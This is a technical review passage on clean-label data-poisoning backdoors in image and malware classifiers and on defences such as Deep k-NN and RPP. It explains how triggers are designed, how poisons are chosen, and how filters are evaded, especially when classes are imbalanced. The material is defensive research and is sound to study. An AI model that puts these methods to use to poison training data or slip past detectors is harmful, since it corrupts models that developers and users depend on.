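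*Narcissus* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) compared poisons with wrong and correct labels on CIFAR-10, using 25 poisons among 50,000 images. A simple patch succeeded on 88.12% of triggered images when the poisons had wrong labels, but on only 2.60% when they had correct ones. With correct labels, about 70% of the target class had to be poisoned before the patch's success rate exceeded 90%. The model's accuracy on clean images of that class then fell from 94% to around 85%, while every other class stayed above 89%, a difference that a developer would notice by comparing the classes.

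In 2019, Turner, Tsipras and Madry proposed lowering p by making the picture's own features harder to use. They either added small changes calculated to confuse a classifier or used an image generator to blend the target class with another class. Both methods require pictures from other classes. In Zeng and colleagues' test with 25 poisons, the first method succeeded 3.21% of the time. Two later methods use feature collision and gradient matching to make altered cat pictures act like fox pictures with the trigger. They also need pictures from other classes, and they succeeded 4.87% and 6.00% of the time.

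### A trigger that points into the class

These earlier attacks used an arbitrary trigger, but Zeng and colleagues calculated one that the network already associates with the target class. Their attacker has examples of that class and knows the general task, such as face recognition, but not which other classes the developer will use.

The attacker first trains a surrogate model on public pictures of other things, then briefly fine-tunes it on the target class. The next step is to find one small pattern δ that minimises

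Σ_x L(x + δ, t)

The sum is over the attacker's examples of the target class t, and L measures how far the surrogate is from giving the label t. The best pattern makes pictures of cats look even more like cats to the network. To push a fox just across the boundary between foxes and cats, an attacker would need to know where that boundary lies. The direction towards the middle of the cat class depends mostly on the cats, so the attacker can estimate it without any pictures of foxes.

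With 25 poisoned images, the attack succeeded on 97.36% of triggered CIFAR-10 images. On PubFig, a dataset of celebrity faces, three poisoned images among 12,454 gave a success rate of 99.89%, and on TinyImageNet, 50 among 100,000 gave 85.81%. Zeng and colleagues emphasise that the attack needs only 0.05% of the training set and 0.5% of the target class, but the 0.5% figure applies to CIFAR-10. TinyImageNet has only 500 images per class, so 50 poisoned images are 10% of the target class.

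The attacker does not need to know the developer's network. Zeng and colleagues tried nine pairings of three network designs, and the attack succeeded at least 82% of the time in each. However, the attacker has to edit the input digitally to use the backdoor, and in these tests the trigger added to the input was three times as strong as the one in the training images. For a physical version, they showed a camera a trigger patch on a phone screen. They published a video of this but no success rate.

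### Choosing unusual examples

Nguyen and colleagues kept simple triggers and asked which pictures the supplier should put them on. By the formula above, a picture that the model finds hard to classify has a low p, so the model learns the trigger more strongly from it. An odd-looking cat with a correct label therefore works a little like a mislabelled fox. The attacker looks for pictures that are already hard instead of making them harder, as Turner and colleagues did.

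Finding them would normally require a model trained on all the classes. Nguyen and colleagues used a public pretrained network instead and scored each picture by its average distance from its k nearest neighbours in the same class:

s(x) = (1/k) Σ_i [1 − cos(z, z_i)]

Here z is the picture's feature vector in the pretrained network, z_i is that of its i-th neighbour, and k was 50. The attacker poisons the pictures with the highest scores. On one CIFAR-10 class, the scores correlated at 0.504 with a standard difficulty measure that does require all the classes.

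The table compares this choice with a random one when the attacker poisons 10% of the target class. The poisoned images make up 1% of CIFAR-10 but 0.38% of GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic sign images whose classes vary in size.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-10, unusual | Traffic signs, random | Traffic signs, unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 45.01% | 91.68% | 5.80% | 10.91% |
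| Faint second image | 37.55% | 52.90% | 41.54% | 47.97% |
| Faint wave pattern | 60.54% | 80.59% | 48.07% | 57.12% |

The gains are much smaller on traffic signs, which look unlike the everyday photographs used to pretrain the network. Nguyen and colleagues also trained a surrogate on the target class and unrelated pictures. This usually helped, but on traffic signs it sometimes did worse than a random choice. With one network and the wave pattern, for example, success fell from 33.90% to 28.98%.

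Selection needs 500 poisons, far more than the 25 the calculated trigger needed on CIFAR-10. But the attacker does not have to train anything, and the method works with any trigger. A developer could also use the same scores to decide which pictures in a delivery to inspect first.

### A pattern designed without any images

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, removed the calculation from trigger design as well. Their attacker needs pictures of the target class only to put the trigger on them. They looked for a pattern that would separate triggered pictures from clean ones as clearly as possible, and measured the separation by

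(α²/2) δᵀΣ⁻¹δ

where δ is the pattern, α is its strength, and Σ describes how pixel values vary together in natural photographs. The value is high when the pattern changes a picture in a way that photographs rarely vary by themselves. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness, so a pattern with sharp contrasts between neighbours stands out. With a simple mathematical model of this similarity, Yang and colleagues could solve for the best pattern on paper.

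The number of poisons they needed varied greatly between datasets. CelebA-8 sorts celebrity faces into eight classes, and IN-100 contains 100 classes of ImageNet.

| Dataset | Poisons | Share of whole set | Share of target class | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-8 | 20 | 0.012% | 0.04% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 0.04% | 0.4% | 95.72% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 0.1% | 10% | 96.39% |
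| IN-100 | 520 | 0.4% | 40% | 83.76% |

The attack on IN-100 requires altering two fifths of a class. A supplier who controls the entire class can do this, but the owner of one website probably can't. With 60 fewer poisoned images, the attack's success rate fell to 59.23%. On CIFAR-10, a single poisoned image gave a success rate of 74.41%.

The attack was also weaker against transformers, a newer family of networks, when Yang and colleagues trained them from scratch on CIFAR-10. With twenty poisons, the attack succeeded 50.23% of the time against one transformer and 35.77% against another. These models were also less accurate on clean images, so they may have learned less from the small dataset. But the attack succeeded between 79% and 85% of the time against transformers and other networks that were pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on poisoned IN-100 data.

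Yang and colleagues also reran earlier attacks and found Narcissus much less successful than originally reported. With 20 poisons on CIFAR-10, it succeeded only 0.53% of the time. This test used a fainter trigger and did not strengthen it at test time, which could explain much of the drop. But in another test, with 500 poisons and settings from the original publication, Narcissus reached only 50.1%, compared with the 97.36% that Zeng and colleagues had reported with 25 poisons. Success seems to depend heavily on implementation details, so the very low poison counts in these papers are best read as what an attacker can achieve under favourable conditions.

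### Benign programs in a malware feed

In malware detection, a supplier can contribute correctly labelled examples without a contract. Security companies need tens to hundreds of millions of programs to train their classifiers, and they get many of these from threat-intelligence platforms, where antivirus engines, not the attacker, assign the labels. Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, examined how an attacker could still plant a backdoor.

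The attacker submits harmless programs that share an unusual combination of properties, and the engines correctly label them as benign. A classifier trained on these files may learn that the combination indicates a safe program. The attacker then gives malware the same properties. Severi and colleagues chose the properties using software that estimates how much each one contributes to a classifier's decisions.

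They tested this on EMBER, a public dataset with 600,000 labelled Windows programs for training, half of them malicious. The attacker added 6,000 benign files, or 1% of the training set and 2% of its benign half. When the attacker could freely set any eight of the 2,351 properties, a decision-tree classifier missed more than 97% of the marked malware that it would otherwise have caught. Its accuracy on ordinary files hardly changed.

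The attacker is limited to changes that keep real programs working. Severi and colleagues built a tool that could safely change only 17 of the properties. With the same number of poisons, the classifier then missed 44% of the marked malware. When they chose a combination that blends in with benign programs, it missed only 17% of the marked malware. In a test on real files, every benign program they managed to mark kept its benign label, but only 61–66% of the marked malware still worked as intended.

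This attacker is better informed than a supplier who sees only one class, because choosing the properties requires data on both benign and malicious files. Severi and colleagues also tested an attacker who had only a fifth of the training data and a different type of classifier from the target's. This attacker used the combination of properties that blends in. Detection of the marked malware fell by about 11 percentage points when poisons made up 1% of the training data, and by about 40 points at 4% (24,000 files). Similar attacks worked on classifiers for PDF files and Android apps.

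### Sunglasses and tennis balls

Most of these triggers require the attacker to edit a file, which someone walking past a camera can't do. That person can still wear sunglasses, so Dao, Doan and Wong (2026) used ordinary objects as triggers in *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*. They photographed ten volunteers with seven objects, including sunglasses and a fake beard, and a set of cats with a tennis ball, a phone or a book.

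The simplest clean-label approach is to supply photographs of the target person wearing the sunglasses. This never worked in the main experiments, because the model could already predict the label from the person's face. Dao and colleagues instead made small pixel changes to photographs of the target without sunglasses. They calculated these changes so that training on the altered photographs would affect the model in much the same way as training on mislabelled photographs of another person in sunglasses.

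They poisoned 10% of the target class, or 0.2–0.3% of the whole set, and fine-tuned all layers of a pretrained network. The table compares the results of their gradient-matching method with those of a dirty-label attack that used real photographs of the object.

| Trigger | Clean-label | Dirty-label |
|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 99.1% | 99.5% |
| Fake beard | 100% | 100% |
| Tennis ball | 75.3% | 73.0% |
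| Phone | 61.5% | 56.4% |

The attacker in these tests could see the training data, knew the network's design and had photographs of the source class with the object. A supplier limited to one class has none of these. When the attacker prepared the tennis-ball poisons with a different network design from the developer's, the attack succeeded at most 2.4% of the time. Using four designs together raised the success rate to between 37.2% and 93.7%, but the four always included the developer's own.

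Ordinary objects can also set off the backdoor by accident, which could expose the attack before the attacker has used it. An earlier version of the study, *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (2024), found that the model made the planted mistake 50.8% of the time when the intended person wore something that resembled the fake beard. When other people wore the real trigger, it made the mistake 12.5% of the time for the beard and 13.9% for sunglasses. A change to the calculation reduced the rates for other people to 3.9% and 2.5%, but look-alike beards still worked about half the time.

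In the 2024 version, the simplest approach did work for one of five pairs of people, with photographs of the target in sunglasses enough for an 81.5% success rate. The model may already have linked that shape to the target because the target's ordinary glasses resembled the sunglasses. Removing the training photographs with the strongest trigger features greatly reduced the attack's success. A developer could therefore look for objects that appear mostly in one class, even without suspecting an attack.

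### What the defences caught

Three of the research teams tested *spectral signatures*, a filter that finds the direction in which the features of a class's examples vary most and removes the examples furthest along it. It should work if the poisoned examples form a distinct group.

| Attack | Poisons removed | Clean examples removed |
|---|---|---|
| Physical object, 2024 version | 97.3% | 19.8% |
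| Malware, rare combination | 16.0% | 15% |
| Malware, combination that blends in | 5.5% | 15% |
| Checkerboard, CIFAR-10 | 0% | 15% |

The malware rows are for the decision-tree classifier. Only the first result is a success, and the developer lost a fifth of the clean examples in achieving it. In the second row, the filter did about as well as deleting files at random.

Removing most of the poisons may not be enough. In the physical-object test, two other filters removed 62% and 73% of them, yet the attack still succeeded 99.7% of the time. Apparently, a few effective poisons caused most of the effect. The 2026 version reports tests of 15 defences. Two filters removed some poisons but often flagged clean data too, and one method of repairing the model worked well.

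For malware, Severi and colleagues had more success with an isolation forest, an algorithm that finds examples that are easy to separate from the rest. When the attacker had used a rare combination of properties, it removed all 6,000 poisons, along with 11,000 to 15,000 harmless files. This worked only when the algorithm was limited to the 32 most important properties. With all of them, it found about 1% of the poisons. Even with the shorter list, it found only 204 of 6,000 poisons that blended in with ordinary programs. However, this concealment weakens the backdoor, as the drop from 44% to 17% shows.

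Some defences rely on signs that are typical of dirty-label attacks. Anti-backdoor learning sets aside the examples with the lowest loss early in training, on the assumption that a model learns poisons unusually quickly. When Zeng and colleagues tried it against 25 poisons, none of the 500 examples it set aside was a poison. Neural Cleanse searches a trained model for a small trigger that makes it predict one class. It missed Narcissus and Checkerboard, whose triggers cover the whole image. Fine-pruning removes neurons that are inactive on clean images, but Narcissus still succeeded at least 90% of the time afterwards. Its trigger probably activates many of the same neurons as real members of the class, so the backdoor is hard to remove without damaging the model.

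Yang and colleagues tested 19 general defences against Checkerboard, and none reliably stopped it without a large loss of accuracy. PoisonSpot, which was designed for clean-label backdoors, found one of the 20 poisons on CIFAR-10 and flagged 74% of the clean images it examined.

Ordinary image processing worked much better. JPEG compression at a quality setting of 85 reduced Checkerboard's success rate to below 1% on both CIFAR-10 and IN-100. It lowered accuracy by about two percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by less than half a point on IN-100. Many pipelines compress images anyway, so the original pattern might not survive normal handling. Strong blurring also stopped the attack on CIFAR-10 and reduced its success rate to 10–13% on IN-100.

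An attacker who expects such processing can adapt by using a coarser pattern and more poisons. Checkerboard then succeeded 48% of the time on CIFAR-10, with five times as many poisons, and 41% on IN-100, with half of the target class poisoned, despite the same compression. It succeeded more often when the attacker strengthened the trigger at test time. Similarly, Zeng and colleagues found that a detector of unusually fine detail caught every image with the original Narcissus trigger but only 59% of those with a smoother one. The smoother trigger needed 16 times as many poisons to reach 90% success.

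## A nearest-neighbour filter when the attacked class is small

Spectral signatures compares each example with the rest of its own class, but a filter can also compare it with neighbours of any class. In feature-collision and convex polytope attacks, poisons labelled "ship" may lie among pictures of frogs in feature space. Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019) used this misplacement to find the poisons in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*. Their filter, Deep k-NN, worked less well when they tested it on a dataset with few frogs.

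The developer uses a trained network to compute the feature vector of every training example. For each example, the filter finds the k other examples with the nearest vectors and counts their labels. It keeps the example if its own label is the most common among them or ties for most common, and removes it otherwise.

Suppose five poisoned ships lie close together among many frogs. With k = 3, a poison's nearest neighbours may all be other poisons, so it stays. With k = 11, at most four of them are poisons, and seven frogs outvote them. In general, poisons can't form a majority around one another if

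k > 2 × (number of poisons)

This rule depends on frogs filling the rest of the neighbourhood. Peri and colleagues found that a poison's neighbours usually came from only two classes, and that most belonged to the source class. Most of the neighbours cannot be frogs if the dataset contains too few of them.

### Results with equal classes

Peri and colleagues first tested the filter on CIFAR-10 with classes of equal size, using only poisons that had worked against an undefended model. The feature-collision test used 16 sets of 50 poisons, with 5,000 images per class and k = 5,000. The convex polytope test used 102 sets of five poisons, with 50 images per class and k = 50. The table compares Deep k-NN with three other ways of removing data.

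| Filter | Feature collision: poisons removed | Clean images lost | Attacks stopped | Convex polytope: poisons removed | Clean images lost | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep k-NN | 799 of 800 | 0.6% | 100% | 510 of 510 | 4.3% | 100% |
| Distance from class average | 395 of 800 | 1.0% | 50% | 509 of 510 | 9.1% | 99.0% |
| One-class SVM, an outlier detector | 168 of 800 | 1.0% | 37.5% | 114 of 510 | 7.1% | 29.9% |
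| Random removal | 84 of 800 | 10.0% | 12.5% | 47 of 510 | 10.0% | 33.2% |

They also tried adversarial training, which makes a network less sensitive to small changes in its input. It stopped 98.6% of the convex polytope attacks but reduced accuracy from about 94% to 85%.

In the second test, Deep k-NN removed about 21 clean images, a loss of 4.3%, to catch five poisons. The distance filter did almost as well partly because it removed a tenth of each class, or five images, which happened to match the number of poisons. Aghakhani and colleagues later tested a similar filter against 25 bullseye polytope poisons. Removing 40% of the dataset lowered the attack success rate only from 75% to 70%.

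They also tested Deep k-NN with different values of k. The table shows how often the bullseye attack still succeeded.

| k | Five poisons | Ten poisons |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 42.5% | 57.75% |
| 4 | 14.75% | 46.75% |
| 8 | 1.25% | 31.25% |
| 10 | 0% | 26.5% |
| 16 | 0% | 8% |
| 22 | 0% | 0.25% |

The attack stopped working when k reached about twice the number of poisons, as the rule predicts. A developer doesn't know that number, so Peri and colleagues recommend setting k to between one and two times the size of the largest class. In their tests, accuracy fell slightly when k was above this range and sharply once k passed four times the class size. When k is that large, a genuine ship has more neighbours than there are ships, so its neighbours include examples from other classes, which can outvote the ships.

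### Five poisoned ships and too few frogs

To test the effect of imbalance, Peri and colleagues used the convex polytope attack with five poisons among 50 ships. They reduced the number of frogs, kept 50 images in every other class and set k to 100. The filter became less effective once there were fewer than 35 frogs, or 0.7 times the size of each other class. That is an imbalance ratio of only about 1.4, and many real datasets are far more imbalanced.

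To illustrate the problem, the table shows how the votes around one poison would split if its 100 nearest neighbours included all the frogs and all 49 other images labelled "ship" in the dataset. Four of those 49 are also poisons.

| Frogs in the dataset | Votes for "frog" | Votes for "ship" | Votes for other classes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 49 | 1 | poison removed |
| 20 | 20 | 49 | 31 | poison stays |
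| 20, copied up to 50 | 50 | 49 | 1 | poison removed |

With 20 frogs, 20 of the 49 ship votes are enough to give the poison a tie, provided that no other class has more. In practice, many ships probably lie too far from the poisons to vote, which would explain why the filter still worked with 35 frogs.

The last row shows the remedy Peri and colleagues proposed. Before running the filter, the developer copies the images in each smaller class until that class is as large as the largest one. If the largest class has N images and a smaller one has n, each image in the smaller class appears N/n times on average, which is 2.5 times for 20 frogs. With this change, the filter stopped nearly every attack, however few frogs there were. A measure that also accounts for wrongly removed clean images improved only a little.

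Copying the frogs also protects genuine ones from the filter. With 20 frogs and k = 100, a genuine frog has at most 19 frog neighbours and at least 81 from other classes, so the filter may remove it. When frogs were scarce, copying them raised the model's test accuracy by 8%, though some of this gain probably came from training on more balanced data. Other filters carry a similar risk. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) says its method, which tracks how examples behave during training, may mistake clean minority-class data for poison, and *RPP* (2026) reports that several backdoor detectors become unreliable when classes are imbalanced.

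A smaller k could also have solved the problem in this example. With k = 11, seven of the 20 frogs would outvote the four other poisons without any copying. But the developer would have to know there were only about five poisons, because a k that is too small lets a larger group through.

The experiment was also easier than many real cases because frogs were scarce only in the fine-tuning data. The network that computed the features had already trained on 4,800 images of each class, including frogs. If a class is rare in the pretraining data too, the network may not place that class's images close together in feature space. Copying an image adds votes at the same point, so it can't correct poor features.

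Aghakhani and colleagues found that most poisons passed the filter when they outnumbered the images in the source class. They also tested an attacked image from outside all the training classes, a photograph of a flower that the attacker wanted the model to classify as a ship. This is like having a source class with no examples. With k = 50, the attack still succeeded 66% of the time. Only a k above 150 stopped it completely, and that removed more than 70 of the roughly 500 images, about 45 of them clean. Duplicating images in small classes would not help here, because the dataset has no flowers.

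### When the target class is small

Peri and colleagues tested copying only when the source class was small. Copying can affect the votes differently when the target class is small, because the developer then also copies the poisons in that class. The following example is a calculation, not an experimental result.

Suppose there are 50 frogs but only 20 images labelled "ship", 12 of which are poisons lying close together among the frogs. With k = 50, each poison's nearest neighbours are 11 other poisons and 39 frogs, so the filter removes it. If the developer first duplicates the images labelled "ship" until there are 50, the 12 poisons become 30. Each poison then has 29 poisons and 21 frogs as neighbours, so the filter keeps it.

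The developer therefore has to count the copies when choosing k. It must be above 60 rather than above 24, so 50 is too low even though it falls within the recommended range. With k = 100, the filter could still remove the poisons, but the vote might be as close as 50 to 49, so a developer who copies small classes should choose a k near the upper end of the range. It would be safer still to run the filter both with and without the copies and check every image that either run flags, but this would take more work.

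Developers often copy rare examples or give them extra weight so that the model learns small classes properly. If the 12 poisons survive the filter, the copying or weighting also multiplies their influence on training by 2.5.

Twelve out of 20 is a large share, but an attacker needs few images to reach it in a small class. *Long-Tailed Backdoor Attack Using Dynamic Data Augmentation Operations* (2024) describes a related effect in a dirty-label attack, where poisons dominate a rare target class. The attacker in that paper controls the whole training process, so the comparison with an outside supplier is limited.

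A small target class does not always make an attack easier. Nguyen and colleagues tested their clean-label backdoor on traffic-sign classes of different sizes, using the faint wave pattern as the trigger and no filter. They poisoned 10% of the target class each time.

| Images in target class | Poisons | Success, random images | Success, unusual images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 150 | 48.07% | 57.12% |
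| 900 | 90 | 43.87% | 44.70% |
| 300 | 30 | 1.66% | 24.36% |
| 150 | 15 | 16.30% | 27.75% |

The attack was weaker in the two smaller classes, probably because poisoning a fixed share of each class gives the attacker fewer poisons there. The classes also show different signs, so size may not explain all of the difference. A fixed number of poisons would be a better test of an attacker who can supply, say, 30 images to any class.

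### Attacks that get past the vote

Peri and colleagues acknowledge that Deep k-NN may fail if poisons do not gather among images of the source class. Gradient-matching poisons don't need to gather there, and Geiping and colleagues found them spread through feature space much like clean images. They tested a general outlier filter, not Deep k-NN, on CIFAR-10 with 4% of the images poisoned, or 2,000 of the 5,000 images in the target class. The filter removed 500 images, of which 248 were poisons. Removing 500 images from that class at random would have caught about 200.

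An attacker who expects a neighbour vote can also try to outvote the clean neighbours. Aghakhani and colleagues suggest adding extra poisons close to the original ones, so that more of them survive. *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes a filter for such clusters. It finds the most common label among an example's nearest neighbours, repeats the count with twice as many neighbours, and flags the example if the most common label changes. For a poisoned ship, the nearest neighbours should be mostly ships and the larger set mostly frogs. If the dataset has few frogs, though, the larger set may not contain enough of them to change the result.

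Attackers can evade neighbour-based filters on other kinds of data. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) designed attacks that bypassed several filters, including one based on nearest neighbours. Adding 3% poisoned data raised a spam classifier's error rate from 3% to 24%. These attacks reduced the model's overall accuracy instead of changing one prediction.

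*TraceGuard* (2026) tested a newer filter for image-text pairs that relies partly on whether neighbouring images and neighbouring texts agree. The filter caught every poison in one attack, but only 12.67% of them when the attacker split the poisons between two alternative wordings. Without the filter, the split version also had a higher success rate than the original, at 33.88% compared with 26.46%.

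Later tests of Deep k-NN on images used classes of equal size, but they show that its performance depends heavily on the attack. In October 2026, Han and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisons and k = 5,000. It removed an average of 19 to 219 of the 500 poisons, depending on the attack and the limit on pixel changes. It caught more when the attacker could change the pixels more, perhaps because larger changes move a poison further into the source class. The 2018 feature-collision poisons, which had visible watermarks, may therefore have been unusually easy to find.

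Even so, the attacks succeeded at most 20% of the time after filtering. With the smallest pixel changes, the filter removed only about 65 of the 500 bullseye poisons, yet the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 20%. The filter may have caught the poisons that had moved furthest and contributed most to the attack.

The result for gradient matching is harder to interpret. Removing about 205 images, 19 of them poisons, reduced the attack's success rate from 75% to 10%, but the model's accuracy also fell by five percentage points. Removing 0.4% of the data should not lower accuracy that much, so the filtered and unfiltered models may have differed in some other way.

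*Have You Poisoned My Data?* (De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini, 2024) used the same setting, with 50 frogs and 50 ships, but poisoned 14% of the dataset, or about 70 images, which is more than the number of frogs. Of the attacks that succeeded without a defence, deep k-NN still let through 66% of bullseye attacks and 48% of gradient-matching attacks, compared with 8% of feature-collision attacks. Enough poisons can therefore outvote the source class even when the classes started out equal in size.

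De Gaspari and colleagues propose comparing averages instead of taking a vote. They describe each image by the mean and variance of its features at many layers of the network, and compute the same description for each class. If an image labelled "ship" is closer to the frog average than to the ship average, the filter removes it. This reduced the average success rate of all three attacks to between 2.9% and 4.2%, and accuracy hardly changed.

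Each class has one average regardless of its size, so a small source class can't be outvoted in the same way. But its average would be less reliable because it would come from fewer images. The ship average also includes the poisons, which would pull it further towards the frogs if there were few genuine ships.

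## Backdoors and mislabelling where some classes are rare

Deep k-NN is a weaker defence when frog images are rare, because there may be too few to outvote the poisons. Rarity can also make the attack itself easier or harder, depending on which class is rare and whether the poisons are mislabelled. Most experiments use mislabelled poisons, and their results do not necessarily apply to clean-label attacks.

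### Relabelling rare digits as a common one

In *RPP*, Lin and colleagues tested a backdoor whose source classes were rare and whose target class was common. They started with MNIST's 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, kept every image of the digit 0, and cut the other nine classes until the imbalance ratio was 2, 10, 100 or 200. They then added a patch as the trigger to random images from the nine small classes and relabelled them as 0, which makes this a dirty-label attack.

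With the number of poisons fixed at 18, the attack success rate rose with the imbalance ratio. But reducing nine classes also shrinks the whole dataset. At a ratio of 200, there are about 6,000 zeros and 30 images of each other digit, so 18 poisons make up 0.3% of the data, compared with 0.03% of the full dataset. Lin and colleagues therefore also compared datasets at the same poisoning rate of 0.3%, which gives the balanced one about ten times as many poisons. The imbalanced dataset was still easier to attack.

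The table shows success rates at this poisoning rate for triggers of different strengths, where strength is the total size of the change to the image.

| Trigger strength | Ratio 1 | Ratio 2 | Ratio 10 | Ratio 100 | Ratio 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 35.6% | 33.5% | 38.3% | 52.1% | 68.0% |
| 4 | 39.2% | 47.9% | 49.4% | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| 6 | 52.3% | 69.6% | 84.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 8 | 90.5% | 90.3% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

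The strongest trigger works on all of these datasets, so imbalance matters most for weaker triggers. The trend is more reliable than the individual figures, which conflict within the paper. The main text reports a success rate above 95% for triggers of strength 0.8 or more on highly imbalanced data, but the appendix reports 36.0% for strength 0.8 at a ratio of 200.

Lin and colleagues attribute the effect to a bias towards the largest class. A model trained on 6,000 zeros and 30 sevens tends to classify ambiguous digits as "0", which makes it easier for the trigger to produce that answer. The model also has few unpoisoned sevens from which to learn the features that distinguish a seven from a zero.

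If this explanation is right, correcting the bias should weaken the attack. Lin and colleagues trained models with logit adjustment, which corrects a model's scores for the size of each class, to test whether their own detector would still work. On CIFAR-10 at a ratio of 200, the adjustment lowered the attack's success rate only from 99.7% to 94.3%. The success rate was so close to 100% without the adjustment that this result is weak evidence about the role of the bias.

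Two attacks that Lin and colleagues classify as clean-label also became more successful. With weak triggers and a poisoning rate of 0.3% on MNIST, the success rate of an attack that adds a faint wave pattern rose from 29.0% on balanced data to 38.2% at an imbalance ratio of 200. The success rate of Sleeper Agent, which uses gradient matching to plant a backdoor, rose from 28.6% to 48.6%. Lin and colleagues do not say which classes these poisons came from, so it is unclear how far the same explanation applies.

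### Three detectors on imbalanced data

Lin and colleagues then ran three existing detectors on the imbalanced digits with the patch trigger and wrong labels. Activation clustering groups the activations in the network's last hidden layer and removes the abnormal clusters. ASSET trains a model to respond differently to clean and poisoned images, one small batch at a time. SCALE-UP multiplies an image's pixel values and flags the image if the model's prediction stays the same. The table shows the share of poisons each detector caught and the share of clean images it wrongly flagged.

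| Imbalance ratio | Activation clustering: caught | Wrongly flagged | ASSET: caught | Wrongly flagged | SCALE-UP: caught | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61.8% | 10.4% | 88.1% | 38.0% | 98.9% | 17.5% |
| 10 | 57.2% | 8.9% | 97.5% | 53.1% | 100.0% | 56.8% |
| 100 | 31.5% | 0.8% | 33.3% | 52.7% | 100.0% | 84.3% |
| 200 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

Activation clustering depends on the poisons forming a visible group, which is difficult when there are 18 of them among 6,000 zeros. ASSET has a similar problem because many of its small batches contain no poison.

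SCALE-UP kept catching the poisons up to a ratio of 100, but at that ratio it also flagged 84.3% of the clean images. A model with a strong bias towards 0 gives the same answer for many images however much their pixels change, so a stable prediction is no longer a sign of poisoning. This explains the false alarms but not the result at a ratio of 200, where SCALE-UP flagged almost nothing. If the bias kept growing, the false alarms should have continued. Lin and colleagues offer no separate explanation for the drop.

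The detectors used the settings recommended in their original publications, without tuning for class imbalance. A developer who adjusted the thresholds might get better results, but would need some known poisoned examples to do so.

### Measuring how predictions change under noise

Lin and colleagues propose a detector that examines each image separately. It uses a score called randomized probability perturbation, or RPP. The developer first trains a preliminary model on the suspect dataset, so that the model learns any backdoor in it. The score of an image x is

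RPP(x) = average over ε of max_k |p_k(x) − p_k(x + ε)|

where p_k is the probability that the model gives to class k, and ε is random noise added to the pixels. In other words, the developer adds noise, finds the class whose probability changed most, and averages that change over several attempts. Three attempts were enough in the experiments.

A model might give a clean photograph of a deer a 90% probability of "deer" before the noise and 50% after it, a change of 0.4. If a trigger dominates the prediction, the probability might fall only from 99% to 97%, a change of 0.02, so low scores are suspicious.

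To decide how low is too low, the developer needs a small set of images known to be clean. The method for setting the threshold is called conformal prediction. With n clean calibration images and a chosen error rate α, the threshold is the score in position ⌈α(n + 1)⌉ when the scores are sorted from lowest to highest, where the brackets mean rounding up. For 100 images and an error rate of 5%, this is the sixth-lowest score. If a new clean image comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 101 positions around the calibration scores. The chance of a false alarm is then 6/101, or about 5.9%, and in general it is at most

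α + 1/(n + 1)

The threshold adapts to the model. It was about 0.5 on balanced data but about 0.001 at a ratio of 200, where noise hardly changed the predictions even for clean images.

Lin and colleagues checked this bound directly by taking both the calibration images and the test images from a reserved pool of 1,000 clean CIFAR-10 images. With 100 calibration images, the false-alarm rate was at most 5.5% in 95% of runs. But in their main comparison of detectors on CIFAR-10, it reached 24.9%. One likely reason is that the preliminary model had trained on the images under inspection but not on the calibration images. Models are usually more confident about images they have trained on, so the clean images under inspection would get lower scores than the calibration images, and the bound would no longer apply.

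Lin and colleagues also claim guaranteed detection of any poison whose trigger exceeds a certain size, which depends on the noise level and the model's probabilities. The published proof appears to show the converse, that a poison with a low score must have a trigger at least that large. This doesn't rule out a poison with a large trigger and a high score, so the measured detection rates are better evidence than the guarantee.

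The next table shows the share of poisons caught on CIFAR-10 for three attacks classified as clean-label. One of them is Narcissus, whose trigger makes images look more like the target class to a network. TED is a detector that tracks how an image's activations change from layer to layer. In every case, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time before filtering.

| Attack | Detector | Ratio 1 | Ratio 2 | Ratio 100 | Ratio 200 |
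|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave pattern | Activation clustering | 78.9% | 66.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wave pattern | TED | 91.1% | 88.0% | 70.3% | 50.4% |
| Wave pattern | RPP | 98.5% | 93.0% | 73.9% | 50.5% |
| Sleeper Agent | Activation clustering | 45.6% | 32.1% | 10.3% | 0.2% |
| Sleeper Agent | TED | 90.3% | 89.9% | 61.2% | 29.7% |
| Sleeper Agent | RPP | 95.0% | 93.8% | 59.2% | 69.7% |
| Narcissus | Activation clustering | 9.3% | 3.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
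| Narcissus | TED | 91.7% | 90.3% | 65.5% | 50.2% |
| Narcissus | RPP | 96.1% | 95.6% | 67.4% | 56.7% |

RPP performs much better than activation clustering, but it still misses 30–50% of these poisons at a ratio of 200. Against Narcissus at that ratio, it also wrongly flagged 23.2% of the clean images, or about 1,200 out of 5,200. The nine small classes contain only 225 images in total, so a developer would need to know how many of the false alarms fall in those classes, which the overall rate does not show. Lin and colleagues warn that unrepresentative calibration images could make false alarms more common in small groups.

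On ten classes from iNaturalist, a naturally imbalanced collection of wildlife photographs, RPP detected between 74.8% and 87.1% of the poisons across six attacks, with false-alarm rates of 10.9–24.3%. An attacker who knows about RPP can make it less effective. When Lin and colleagues used a weaker patch and raised the poisoning rate to 10% to compensate, RPP detected 99.7% of the poisons on balanced CIFAR-10 data but 46.5% at an imbalance ratio of 200.

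### When the target class is rare

A clean-label attacker can only poison examples of the target class, so a rare target class limits the number of poisons. Pang and colleagues compared target classes of different sizes in *Long-Tailed Backdoor Attack Using Dynamic Data Augmentation Operations*. Their attacker controls the whole training process, but the two clean-label attacks they included for comparison only alter training images, so those results are still relevant to data collection.

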